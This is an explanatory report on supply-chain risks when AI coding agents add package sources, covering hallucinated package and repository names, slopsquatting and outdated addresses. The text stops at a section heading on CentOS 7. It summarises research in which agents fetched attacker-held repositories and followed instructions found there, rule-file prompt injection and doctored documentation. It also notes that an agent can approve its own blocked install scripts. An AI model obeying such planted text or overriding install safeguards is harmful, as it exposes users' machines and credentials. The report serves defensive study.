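# Supply-chain risks when AI agents configure software sources and package repositories

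## What a package source is and what an agent changes when it adds one

Almost every program depends on code that other people wrote and published. This code is distributed in *packages*, each with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. A *package manager*, such as apt on Debian and Ubuntu Linux, pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, finds, downloads and installs packages. It downloads them from a *package source*, which could be a public service with millions of packages or a folder on one company's web server. Whoever controls the source has a lot of influence over what gets installed on the machine. Security researchers call all the publishers, servers and build tools behind a finished program its *software supply chain*. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches victims through software the victims choose to install.

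Only developers and system administrators used to choose package sources, but *language-model agents* now do so as well. Such an agent consists of a language model and a program that runs its commands. The model writes a command, the program runs it in a shell and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops. An agent asked to get a project running may install dozens of packages, and it may add another source if the usual one lacks a package. The addition is typically a single line of text, but it can determine where software comes from long after the agent has finished.

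### Registries, repositories and mirrors

A *registry* stores packages under names, so users can request a package without knowing which server holds it. Most programming languages have one main registry. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) examines code that language models wrote for users of five of them: npm for Node.js, PyPI for Python, Packagist for PHP, RubyGems for Ruby and CPAN for Perl. Linux distributions keep their packages in repositories, which serve much the same purpose. A *mirror* is a copy of a registry or repository at another address. Mirrors spread the load, and some also preserve code. According to The Go Blog, the default mirror for the Go language can keep serving code that is no longer available at its original location.

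A *third-party source* belongs to someone other than the operating system's distributor or the language's main registry. People often have good reason to add one. The Debian Wiki gives the example of the Opera browser, which Debian cannot review because its source code is not public. A user who decides to trust Opera can add its repository, then install and upgrade the browser with the usual tools.

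Agents now have their own registries. *AI vs Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes ClawHub, which opened in January 2026 to serve the agent program OpenClaw. By April it held more than 58,800 *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. The header of a skill file can list packages to install through npm, pip and the Mac package manager Homebrew, so a document that an agent reads for guidance can also lead it to install software from other package sources.

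### One install, step by step

Suppose a user wants a database server that Debian does not ship. The vendor runs a repository at `apt.example.com`, apt's settings already contain a line for it, and the user types `apt-get install exampledb`.

The command contains a name but no address, so apt looks the name up in the package lists it downloaded from every configured source at the last `apt-get update`. Pip looks for a source when it installs the package. According to its manual, pip checks whether each argument is a web address, then a local directory, then a local file, and otherwise looks it up as a name in an index (pip's word for a registry). If the argument is a web address, pip therefore doesn't look that package up in the index.

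The domain name system translates the host name in the source's address, such as `apt.example.com`, into the numerical address of a server. The server may answer the request or redirect it elsewhere. If the owner has let the name lapse, it may not lead to any server. A familiar name doesn't prove that the same organisation still holds it.

Apt uses hashes and a signing key to check the package list before relying on it. A *hash* is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte changes the value, so two parties can tell whether they hold the same file by comparing a few dozen characters. A *signing key* lets a repository's operator sign a file so that anyone with the public half of the key can detect later changes. According to APT's manual, the Debian archive computes a hash for each package and writes it into a file named `Packages`, then writes the hashes of all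 the `Packages` files into a file named `Release` and signs it. On the user's machine, apt verifies the signature on `Release`, uses the hashes in `Release` to check `Packages`, and uses the hashes in `Packages` to check the software. One signature therefore covers tens of thousands of files, but it only shows that they came from the archive, not that their code is safe.

Then the *resolver*, the part of the package manager that picks versions, chooses one release of `exampledb` and of everything it depends on, usually the newest that meets the stated requirements. Users can narrow its choice with a *pin*, which specifies one exact version, as in `SomePackage==1.0.4`. A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package a project installs, usually with a hash for each, so that anyone who installs the project later gets the same files. Some lockfiles omit the hashes. For example, the lockfile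 written by ClawHub's client lists each skill's version and installation time but nothing that would reveal an altered file.

After downloading a package file, the package manager can compare its hash with the expected one. Apt takes the expected hash from the signed list. Pip requires hashes from the user only if a requirements file contains them or the user sets `--require-hashes`. The Go language's built-in package manager, the `go` command, is stricter by default. According to Go's reference manual, a file named `go.sum` holds a hash for each dependency, and if a download does not match, the command reports a security error and deletes the download. If `go.sum` does not yet list a package, the command can check the hash against a public database.

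Many packages also include code from strangers that runs during installation, before the user starts the program they wanted. According to Debian's *Package maintainer scripts and installation procedure*, a package can include scripts named `preinst` and `postinst`, which the package system runs when it installs or upgrades the package, and two more for removal. These scripts run with administrator rights because apt needs those rights to write to system directories. Python packages that come only as source code can run a build script with the user's rights. Homebrew evaluates the code in installation recipes, including those from collections that outsiders maintain.

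For sixteen years, the npm package manager ran any `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall` script that a dependency contained, and attackers exploited this heavily. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 runs such scripts only if the user has allowed them, and that it no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or plain web addresses without permission. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), published a month earlier, explained that the block also covers packages that have no script but include a recipe for compiling native code, because npm used to start that compilation automatically. pnpm, a rival package manager for the same registry, had turned dependency scripts off in January 2025, according to release dates that Stéphane Robert took from the registry.

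The new default addresses only attacks that run during installation. A package whose install script never ran still contains code that runs when a program imports it. Older npm versions, which many build machines will keep for some time, don't have this default. An agent with shell access can also approve install scripts itself by running `npm approve-scripts`, the command npm's documentation recommends for maintaining the list of allowed packages in the project's `package.json` file.

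### Where each package manager keeps its sources

In every common package manager a source is a short piece of configuration.

| Package manager | Where the setting lives | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| apt | `/etc/apt/sources.list` and files in `/etc/apt/sources.list.d/` | `deb [signed-by=/etc/apt/keyrings/vendor.asc] https://apt.example.com stable main` |
| pip | `pip.conf`, or the variable `PIP_INDEX_URL` | `index-url = https://pypi.example.com/simple` |
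| npm | `.npmrc` | `@myscope:registry=https://npm.example.com` |
| Go | environment variables, or the user's `go/env` file | `GOPROXY=https://proxy.example.com,direct` |
| conda | `.condarc` | `conda config --add channels conda-forge` |

The apt line gives an address, a release (`stable`) and a section of the archive (`main`). APT's *sources.list* lists this one-line format as deprecated in favour of a multi-line one, but support for it will last until at least 2029. The `signed-by` option in square brackets names the signing key that apt should accept for this repository. The Debian Wiki's *Instructions for using a third-party repository* points out that if the vendor's key is in apt's global key store instead, apt accepts that vendor's signature on every other repository that has no `signed-by` option, including official Debian repositories. Someone who meant to trust the vendor only for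 its database would then also be trusting it to sign Debian's own packages.

Pip's `index-url` setting replaces PyPI with another index, while `extra-index-url` adds an index alongside PyPI without giving either one priority. Both can be set in a configuration file for the whole system, one user or one Python environment. According to pip's *Configuration*, a narrower file overrides a broader one, an environment variable overrides the files, and a command-line option overrides everything. The command `pip config set global.index-url`, followed by an address, changes the index for all later pip commands without anyone having to open a file.

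npm likewise reads several `.npmrc` files: one in the project's folder, one in the user's home folder, one for the whole machine and one built in. The sample line redirects only packages whose names begin with `@myscope`; a line that starts with plain `registry=` redirects the rest.

In Go, the `GOPROXY` variable lists the places to download packages from, and `GOSUMDB` names the public database of hashes used to check them. The defaults are `GOPROXY=https://proxy.golang.org,direct` and `GOSUMDB=sum.golang.org`. Google runs both the mirror and the database, and `direct` means that Go tries the code's own repository if the mirror does not have it. An agent that changes only `GOPROXY` changes where the code comes from but keeps the independent check. Setting `GOSUMDB=off` removes that check for every package that `go.sum` does not already list.

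Conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing, calls its sources *channels*. A user can name one for a single command, as in this example from conda's *Channels*, `conda install scipy --channel conda-forge`. The similar-looking line in the table instead saves the channel to the user's settings. According to conda's *Managing channels*, it also puts the new channel ahead of those already listed.

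Some software dispenses with a package manager for its first installation. The official instruction for installing the Rust programming language on Linux or macOS is

`curl --proto '=https' --tlsv1.2 -sSf https://sh.rustup.rs | sh`

Here `curl` downloads a script and the vertical bar passes it to the shell, which runs it immediately. This combines the separate steps of the apt install into one. There is no signed list to consult first, and the encrypted connection to the server is the only check on the script before it runs. The publisher decides what the script does, and some scripts add a repository to apt's settings. A Debian developer writing at grep.be objects that vendors ask users to run these unsigned scripts with administrator rights, even though everyone tells users never to do that.

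### Why the setting outlasts the task

A package source keeps supplying packages after it is added, whereas an installed package stays as it is until someone upgrades it. Debian's *Understanding and managing package trust* illustrates the difference with a user who adds a stranger's archive to install one small program. The archive also contains doctored copies of `libc6`, a library that nearly every Linux program uses, and of the remote-login tool `ssh`, both with higher version numbers than Debian's own. Apt installs them at the next routine upgrade, and the user notices nothing. Apt accepts any package in an archive unless the source line uses the `Include` option to restrict it to named packages. Ubuntu's *Third party repository usage* advises against third-party software in general, and says that a third-party repository has security implications beyond the trust a user must place in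 any unaudited program.

How long the exposure lasts depends on where the agent put the setting. A command-line option applies only to that command, and an environment variable normally lasts until the session ends. A line in `.condarc`, `pip.conf` or apt's source folder stays until someone notices and deletes it.

Some settings can also spread to other machines. A project's `.npmrc` file is stored with its code, so it can reach every colleague who downloads the project. An agent that sets up software in a container usually writes its commands into a *Dockerfile*, a file of instructions that Docker follows to build a self-contained system image. Each time Docker runs those steps afresh, it adds the same source, possibly on machines that the agent never touched. Continuous integration services, which build and test a project automatically when its code changes, work from similar files. Li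 and Gao describe how such a service reads a configuration file in the project and fetches the components it names at each run. Developers also copy Dockerfiles and build configurations between projects. An address that was safe when an agent added it may later have a different owner, or none. Li and Gao call a name or domain a *dangling reference* if code still points to it but it has expired or never existed, and anyone may be able to claim it.

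### What differs when an agent adds the source

A person who pastes a line from an old tutorial runs most of these risks too, but an agent increases them in several ways. An agent often doesn't look up the current instructions, and then the address it types comes from documents its model saw in training, some of them years old. Li and Gao gave 439,138 prompts to four GPT and Llama models, whose answers named packages, domains and GitHub accounts that did not exist or that their owners had since withdrawn or moved. Those models are well behind the current ones and only wrote code for a developer to use, so the result is evidence about what models remember but doesn't measure how often a current agent installs the wrong thing. An agent also runs its commands itself, which removes the pause in which a developer might have looked twice at a name, and a person may review little of what it did.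 Nesbitt, discussing a list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP, argues that a developer at a terminal might notice a suspicious install script in the output, but an agent running the same command during a "fix build" task will not. He adds that the script then has all of the agent's permissions, which are often broad. He explains how this could happen but gives no measured rates, and his argument is strongest for agents whose users have approved installs in advance. Requiring an agent to ask before each command restores some of the pause, if the person reads the request.

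### Three ways for it to go wrong

An install can fail because the address no longer works, the package is gone, or a signature does not match. The package manager then stops with an error. When its author withdrew the small package `left-pad` from npm in 2016, thousands of builds broke within hours. This is the mildest of the harms discussed here because the failure is visible and the damage is lost time. It matters mainly because an agent with a task to finish will usually look for another way to get the software.

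Even without an attacker, an install can succeed but deliver the wrong version of a genuine package from an honest publisher. The release may be older than the user intended, perhaps with a known security hole, or it may be newer and behave differently. An agent that repairs a broken build by deleting the lockfile and generating a new one from loose requirements can change the versions of many packages at once, and the build may well pass.

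An install can also deliver hostile code, meaning code placed there to harm whoever runs it. Nesbitt cites a poisoned npm release that coding agents installed automatically and that sent out victims' login keys and access tokens. Even the exact release the user asked for can contain a back door.

A line of configuration that points to a vendor's domain produces an error once the domain has expired, but if a stranger registers the domain, the same line may start to work again and fetch whatever the stranger has put there. An agent that checks only whether the command finished without an error can detect the failed install, but it cannot tell an outdated or malicious release from the package the user wanted.

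## How agents choose a package source

Most install commands give only a package's name and leave the source to the package manager's settings. The agent chooses the source when it adds a repository, runs an installation script from a website, changes an index setting or copies a project from GitHub. The package name can also affect where software comes from, because a name on an open registry usually belongs to whoever registered it first. An agent that gets the name slightly wrong will get a different publisher's package or find no package at all.

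A language model produces names and addresses as it does any other text, by continuing the text it has been given. This *context* contains the user's request, standing instructions from the operator (the company or person who set the agent up), the files the agent has opened and the results of its earlier commands and searches. If the context doesn't contain an address, the model generates one from what it retained in training. A user who reads the finished command cannot tell whether the agent copied the address from the vendor's website or made it up.

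### What the model remembers

Relying on the agent's memory works well for addresses that appeared often in the training data and haven't changed, such as PyPI's, but badly for projects that are new, obscure or have since moved. Li and Gao found that some of the addresses in generated code led nowhere or were free for anyone to claim. Unless the agent happens to search first, nothing checks a remembered address before the command runs.

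The first large measurement, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the packages that models name exist. The researchers gave 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama, programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. They then checked the package names against full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for models with publicly available weights. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command. The researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed, as a user might after an error message, so the figures mostly count suggestions and are weak evidence about installs.

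*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested newer models on the same tasks in April 2026. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with downloadable weights, was 4.8%, higher than for both Claude models but lower than for GPT-5.4-mini. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight such models did not exist.

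Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates of these errors, partly because they counted many correct import names as invented packages. A Python program can import a package under a different name from the one pip installs (`opencv-python`, for example, is imported as `cv2`). Fixing this mistake and others lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

A model can check its own answer only if it has learned the real names. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether a given Python package was valid, three were right more than 75% of the time. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about agent skills, the instruction folders described earlier, most of which appeared after the models' training ended. The models rejected about 90% of all names and distinguished real from invented names no better than chance.

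### Guessing who owns a repository

A GitHub address includes both the owner's account name and the project's name, as in `github.com/owner/project`, but people usually remember only the project. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models supply the missing owner. They gave six models the bare name of a project and asked for a shell command to *clone* it, which means copying its code to the user's machine. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's trending list. Five older projects, created between 2013 and 2018, served as controls, and each had more than 180,000 stars (user bookmarks). Each model answered 100 times for each project, for a total of 9,000 answers. The researchers queried the models directly, without a coding application that could have searched the web.

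| Model | Wrong owner, ten recent projects | Wrong owner, five old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |

On average, 92.4% of answers about recent projects named the wrong owner, compared with 0.9% for old projects. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a recent project and a model, none of 100 answers was right. The few recent projects that a model got right had appeared before its training data ended, so the most likely explanation for the errors is that the models had never seen the other projects.

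The 92% counts every wrong owner, including harmless ones. Many answers named an existing account unrelated to the project, and some contained a placeholder such as `username`. In 27% of the answers (1,602 of 6,000), the owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered the account. Often this was because the model had used the project's name as the owner's name. The 27% is a better guide to the risk of a takeover, but it leaves out accidents in which the wrong owner exists and has a project of the same name, so the user gets the wrong code without an error.

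Ten new, trending projects are also not a fair sample of what people ask agents to fetch. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since the test. The training data for those models may well include these ten projects, but next month's trending projects will be as new to them as these ten were to the 2025 models.

### Why repetition matters more than the error rate

A package name invented by a model usually does no harm while nobody owns it, because the install fails. It becomes dangerous when an attacker registers it and waits for people to follow the model's suggestion, a practice called *slopsquatting*. The attacker has to know the name in advance, so the risk depends on how often the model produces the same wrong name.

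If *N* users make the same request and the model answers with the invented name *x* with probability *p(x)*, whoever registers *x* can expect up to *N × p(x)* installs. The error rate is the sum of *p* over all the wrong names, so it doesn't show how often each one appears. A model that gives the same wrong name in 2% of its answers sends 20 of every 1,000 users to that name. If a model is wrong in 20% of its answers but never repeats a wrong name, an attacker has nothing worth registering.

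Models often invent the same package name again when given the same prompt. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Settings that exclude improbable words did not lower the error rate, which suggests that the invented name is often the model's most probable answer. If so, making the output less random would not prevent the error.

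Spira and colleagues found the same unevenness with repository addresses. In 12 of their 60 combinations, a single address made up at least 90% of the answers, and in a few of those cases it was the correct one. In other combinations, the answers included as many as 91 different addresses. An attacker can also exploit a repeated wrong address only if the name in it is still available to register. For one project, Claude Opus 4.5 gave Anthropic's GitHub account as the owner in all 100 answers, but a stranger can't exploit that error because Anthropic already holds the account.

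In the largest study of repetition, Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests for a skill to 12 configurations (four models on their own and eight agents). A third of the requests came from developer forums, and the researchers wrote the rest from descriptions of real skills. They counted a name as invented only if it appeared in none of the registries they searched and in no skill file on GitHub. By that test, each configuration invented between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names it recommended. These rates are higher than those for packages, partly because skills are new.

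They then gave 500 of the requests to seven configurations, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name for a request 7.8 times in 10 on average, the most of any configuration, while the open models repeated theirs 1.5 to 2.0 times. Across all seven, the 500 most frequent invented names made up 57% of the recommendations of skills that did not exist. Registering those 500 names would probably catch a smaller share in practice, because each request was run ten times in identical words, so the same error could be counted ten times. Real users phrase their requests differently and ask for other things.

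All five of the models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a package registered under one of those names could reach users of several providers. Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had once hosted malware, which PyPI or npm had since removed.

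### The project's own files

An agent working on an existing project often doesn't need to recall package versions or sources from memory, because the project's lockfile, `.npmrc` file or Dockerfile may already specify them. If the agent runs the standard install command, it adopts those choices. They are good choices if the maintainers keep the files current, but the agent doesn't normally check whether a source still has the same owner.

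Project files seem to make agents more careful about versions. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) written by five coding agents. Only 1.3% added a new dependency. Agents gave a version requirement for 75% of the added packages, whereas earlier research had found that chat models mentioned versions in about 9% of conversations about libraries. Twist and Zhang think the difference probably comes from the agents' access to the whole project. Pull requests record only what an agent finally proposed, so they leave out packages it installed along the way to get a test running.

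Agents may also specify a package version with a known vulnerability. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of the versions that agents introduced when adding or updating packages, compared with 1.6% for humans. Patched versions were often available. However, 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices could only be fixed by moving to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 12.9% of the humans' vulnerable choices.

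Many projects now also contain a file of instructions for agents, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. More than 60,000 public projects on GitHub have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The files did not significantly improve the agents' success at fixing bugs and adding features, and they raised the cost by more than 20% on average. However, the agents followed the instructions well, so a line telling them to use the company's internal registry is likely to work. If the company moves its registry and nobody updates the file, agents are likely to follow the outdated line too.

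Anyone who can edit the file can exploit the same tendency. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called *prompt injection*. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tests this on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and shows that text planted in a project's rule file can change which package an agent names. A reviewer who examines code closely may read a file of written advice much less carefully.

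### Vendor documentation

The vendor's current installation page should be the best guide to its software. Some vendors also publish an `llms.txt` file that directs language models to their documentation. If the installation page is up to date and really belongs to the vendor, an agent that opens it gets a package source address that somebody maintains. The usual way to verify that the page belongs to the vendor is to reach it from an address one already trusts. An agent that found the page through a search or an address it remembered still has to check whether that search result or address can be trusted.

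An agent can get a skill's identifier wrong even when it has the official instructions. ClawHub, the skill registry, supplies a guide that agents load whenever a user wants to install a skill. Each skill has a displayed title and a separate identifier, which may differ considerably from the title. Spira and colleagues asked the agent OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by their titles, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 runs, it produced an identifier that nobody had registered. Sometimes it turned the title into a plausible identifier, and sometimes it dropped a word, often "skill" itself. The researchers suspect that the model treats "skill" as filler because the guide uses the word so often. They had picked skills with names likely to cause trouble, so the 91% failure rate is not an estimate for the average skill.

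Attackers also write documentation. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm ReversingLabs named PromptMink and attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Some were bait packages that offered functions for cryptocurrency programs and contained no malicious code. In their README files (the introductory page of a package), the attackers boasted about how well the packages worked. The bait packages depended on many ordinary packages and a few malicious ones that stole credentials. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers substituted another, and the bait kept whatever reputation it had built up.

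Pezo concludes from the number of packages and the style of their README files that coding agents may have been the intended readers. Two cases support this. In January 2026 a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, said it had used one of the bait packages because it had a function the bot needed. In February a change that lists Claude Opus as co-author added the same package to a developer's automated trading program. The listing shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it. Pezo also writes that the group's packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but two cases are too few to establish that, and the article gives no count of human victims for comparison.

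Laboratory work makes the mechanism plausible. *ImportSnare* (2025) steered which library a model recommended by adding doctored programming manuals to the documents the model retrieves before writing code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the method succeeded more than half the time for Rust programs. An attacker can test a text on the same model that victims use and revise it until it works, which is much harder to do with human readers, though a well-written manual might fool them too.

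### Web search

Agents can search for an address they don't remember, and searching greatly improved accuracy in the repository tests. Spira and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent, with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The trials yielded 1,381 usable addresses. Of these, 877 of 939 (93.4%) were correct when the agent had searched first, compared with 4 of 442 (0.9%) when it had not.

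How often the agent searched depended heavily on the model. In a separate test on the ten recent projects, again in Cursor CLI, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two newer Gemini models searched in 59% to 99% of runs and got the owner wrong in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31%. It got the owner right in the runs where it searched and in no others, and its error rate averaged 71.5%.

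The application seems to matter as well. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in about 15% of runs on the same projects, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. Spira and colleagues call the application "the critical variable", but their comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect, because the Gemini models in Cursor CLI were newer.

Web search is less useful to an agent when the results relate to a skill's name but don't show whether the skill exists. Most of the configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested could search the web, and were instructed to do so before recommending a skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented 49.4% of the distinct names it gave. The invented names tended to describe a common task or borrow the name of a familiar program, so searches returned many relevant pages. Those pages showed that the task or program was real, but not that any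 registry had a skill of that name.

Checking the registry itself is a better test. When Yuan and colleagues gave four open models a short list of real skills that resembled the request, the share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but none of the models found the right skill in more than 16% of cases. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval cut the rate of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%.

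A registry lookup has a more basic limit, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues explained in *Package Hallucinations* (2025). Once someone has registered the invented name, the lookup succeeds. The attacker can add a convincing README file and a website, which a web search will then find. Search results can be influenced in any case, and *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) studies web pages written to sway the recommendations of models that search. Searching protects an agent well against misremembered package names, but much less against someone who has prepared for the search.

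### Instructions from the user and the operator

When the user supplies the full address of a package source, the agent installs from it without having to guess. The result is then only as reliable as the user's information, which may come from an old tutorial. If the user supplies only a name, the model chooses the source, and small differences in the wording of the request have a surprisingly large effect on its choice.

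Spira and colleagues tried nine ways of asking for the same repository. Gemini 3 Flash in Cursor CLI searched in 99% of runs and was wrong in 12% when told to "clone" one of five projects. It searched in only 2% and was wrong in 98% when asked to "print a shell command to clone" it, presumably because this sounds like a request for text, which a model can answer without using its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with the first wording (79% wrong) than with the second (50%). Questions worked best on most projects, but every type of wording led to errors more than half the time with at least one model.

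The six-model test used the "print" wording, while the test of the ten recent projects in Cursor CLI used "clone". Some of GPT-5.1's improvement from 99.9% wrong to 8% or less may therefore come from the wording rather than the application.

Operators can add standing instructions, such as a rule to verify every name or to install only from a certain registry. These instructions are plain text, so they influence the model but don't guarantee that it complies. Yuan and colleagues told every configuration to return nothing if it was unsure. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, returned no skill for 90.9% of requests, but 34.6% of the distinct names it did return were invented.

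What happens after a wrong choice depends on how the agent treats the files it has fetched. For one more trending project, Spira and colleagues took control of the wrong address that models gave most often, and observed six coding assistants. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Cursor, 7 of 20 runs fetched the wrong repository, and in 5 of those 7 the agent carried out instructions that it found there:

7/20 × 5/7 = 5/20 = 25%

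The other assistants and models ranged from 20% to 65%. These samples are small and come from a single project, so the estimates are imprecise. With 5 successes in 20 runs, for example, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 47%. The second fraction is still the more worrying one, since no assistant refused because of the files' contents. After fetching the repository, the agents treated it like any other project the user had asked for.

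When the researchers reported this, most of the companies treated the problem as outside the scope of their security programmes. GitHub replied that creating repositories under unclaimed names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the agents. Cursor's bounty programme excludes prompt injection, and Anthropic's excludes invented names. Google filed a bug with the product team. ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest names and having agents look up a skill before installing it.

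## Outdated and unresolvable addresses

An outdated address is harder to recognise as a mistake than an invented name because it once worked, sometimes for years. The vendor published it, reputable tutorials repeat it, and a web search returns many pages that list it. The agent reproduces the address correctly, but the server behind it has changed.

### Why old addresses survive

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, is an example of how old addresses come to outnumber new ones. For seven years the project published its Linux packages only through Google-hosted repositories, at `apt.kubernetes.io` and `yum.kubernetes.io`. It opened a replacement, `pkgs.k8s.io`, in August 2023. By then, years of installation guides, Dockerfiles and forum answers named the old addresses, and few of the people who wrote them had reason to correct them. The old addresses would have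 been far more common than the new one in the training data of a model trained soon afterwards, so the model would be more likely to produce them. The new address becomes more common as people write new guides, so recent models probably do better with it. They will have the same trouble with repositories that moved shortly before or after their training ended.

A page that announces a repository's move can also spread the old address. Kubernetes (2023) printed the old apt line in full so that readers could look for it in their settings. Kubernetes' *pkgs.k8s.io* (2023), which introduced the new repositories, still contains a promise that the old packages will be "available for the foreseeable future", close to a later note that they became unavailable in March 2024. Someone who reads the whole page can tell which statement is current, but an agent that receives only an extract from a search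 tool may see the promise without the note.

Old projects also contain outdated addresses, regardless of what the model remembers. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds real projects as they stood at an earlier date, reports that many of them have unavailable packages and missing system libraries. Instruction files written for agents also become outdated. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) uses three test cases from active GitHub projects, one of which is an outdated line that tells the agent where to go.

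### What the agent sees

An outdated address can fail in six ways, and the agent sees something different in most of them.

| What has happened | What the agent typically sees | Does the command fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The domain does not resolve | `Could not resolve host` | Yes |
| The server answers, but the files are gone | `404 Not Found`, and from apt `does not have a Release file` | Yes |
| The address redirects | Nothing unusual | Usually not |
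| The repository is frozen and gets no security fixes | Nothing unusual | No |
| The repository has no packages for this operating-system release | Usually the same 404 as when the files are gone | Yes |
| The signing key has expired or the operator has replaced it | `is not signed`, or another signature error | Yes |

An agent often can't tell from an error what is wrong. When a repository drops one operating-system release, apt requests that release's `Release` file and gets a 404, just as it would if the whole repository had closed. For example, Christoph (2026) announced in *Questing retired, bullseye will follow* on 3 August 2026 that the PostgreSQL database's apt repository had moved its Ubuntu 25.10 packages to `apt-archive.postgresql.org` and would move its Debian 11 packages there at the end of the month. The main repository still serves newer releases, so an agent that then checks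 the vendor's installation page may find the same address it just tried.

The signature error can be misleading too. *apt update failing with Kubernetes*, from the build service CircleCI, describes a case in which apt reported that the repository at `pkgs.k8s.io` "is not signed" because the machine's key was missing or invalid. The fix it gives is to download the current key. An agent that takes the message literally might conclude that the operator's packages have no signature to check.

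A repository address that no longer works doesn't always stop an installation. *The legacy package repositories has been removed*, a bug report about the closed Kubernetes repositories, includes apt's warning that package lists it failed to fetch "have been ignored, or old ones used instead". If a script ignores the error and continues, the next install can use a list that apt downloaded weeks earlier.

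Redirects rarely produce a message because repositories use them routinely. The Kubernetes project planned for `pkgs.k8s.io` to send each user to a nearby mirror, and warned that it could not supply a fixed list of the servers involved. An agent therefore can't treat a redirect as a sign of trouble. GitHub also redirects requests for a project's old address after the owner changes the account name, unless someone else registers the old name.

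A frozen repository, one that stays online but whose operator no longer publishes updates there, is the hardest failure to notice because the server responds, the signature is valid, the hashes match and the package installs. Some operators guard against this by putting an expiry date in the signed `Release` file, after which apt rejects the file. Without that date, apt cannot distinguish a repository whose operator has stopped publishing from one that has had nothing new to publish.

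### The Kubernetes repositories

The retirement of the old Kubernetes package repositories involved most of these failures, one after another. The project announced the new repositories on 15 August 2023, deprecated the old ones on 31 August and planned to freeze them around 13 September. It intended to remove them in January 2024 but did so on 4 March.

For almost six months, the old address worked but received no new packages. The last ones published there were from September 2023, so the newest version available was 1.28.2. Patches from October onwards and every release from 1.29 appeared only at the new address. Anyone who ran the old installation commands that winter got a genuine, correctly signed but outdated copy of Kubernetes, without an error. After 4 March the same commands returned a 404, which was the first clear sign for many users that they had been missing updates.

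The Kubernetes project didn't move users to the new address automatically, because it considered this technically difficult and risky. Users had to replace the old address and download a new signing key. An agent that uses the new address with the old key will get a signature error even though the repository is working properly.

Old instructions can fail even with the new address. The new repository has no packages for Kubernetes versions before 1.24. The project also changed how it numbers packages, so a tutorial that pins `1.28.0-00` will fail although the repository contains that release as `1.28.0-1.1`.

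The new address can also become outdated, because each minor version of Kubernetes has its own repository. The sample apt line in the 2023 announcement contains the address `https://pkgs.k8s.io/core:/stable:/v1.28/deb/`, in which readers are meant to replace `v1.28` with the version they use. If an agent reproduces the line from memory without changing the version, it adds a repository that contains only version 1.28, which dates from 2023, and its patches. apt will then never upgrade Kubernetes past 1.28, and it will not report a problem.

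### The CentOS 7 mirror list

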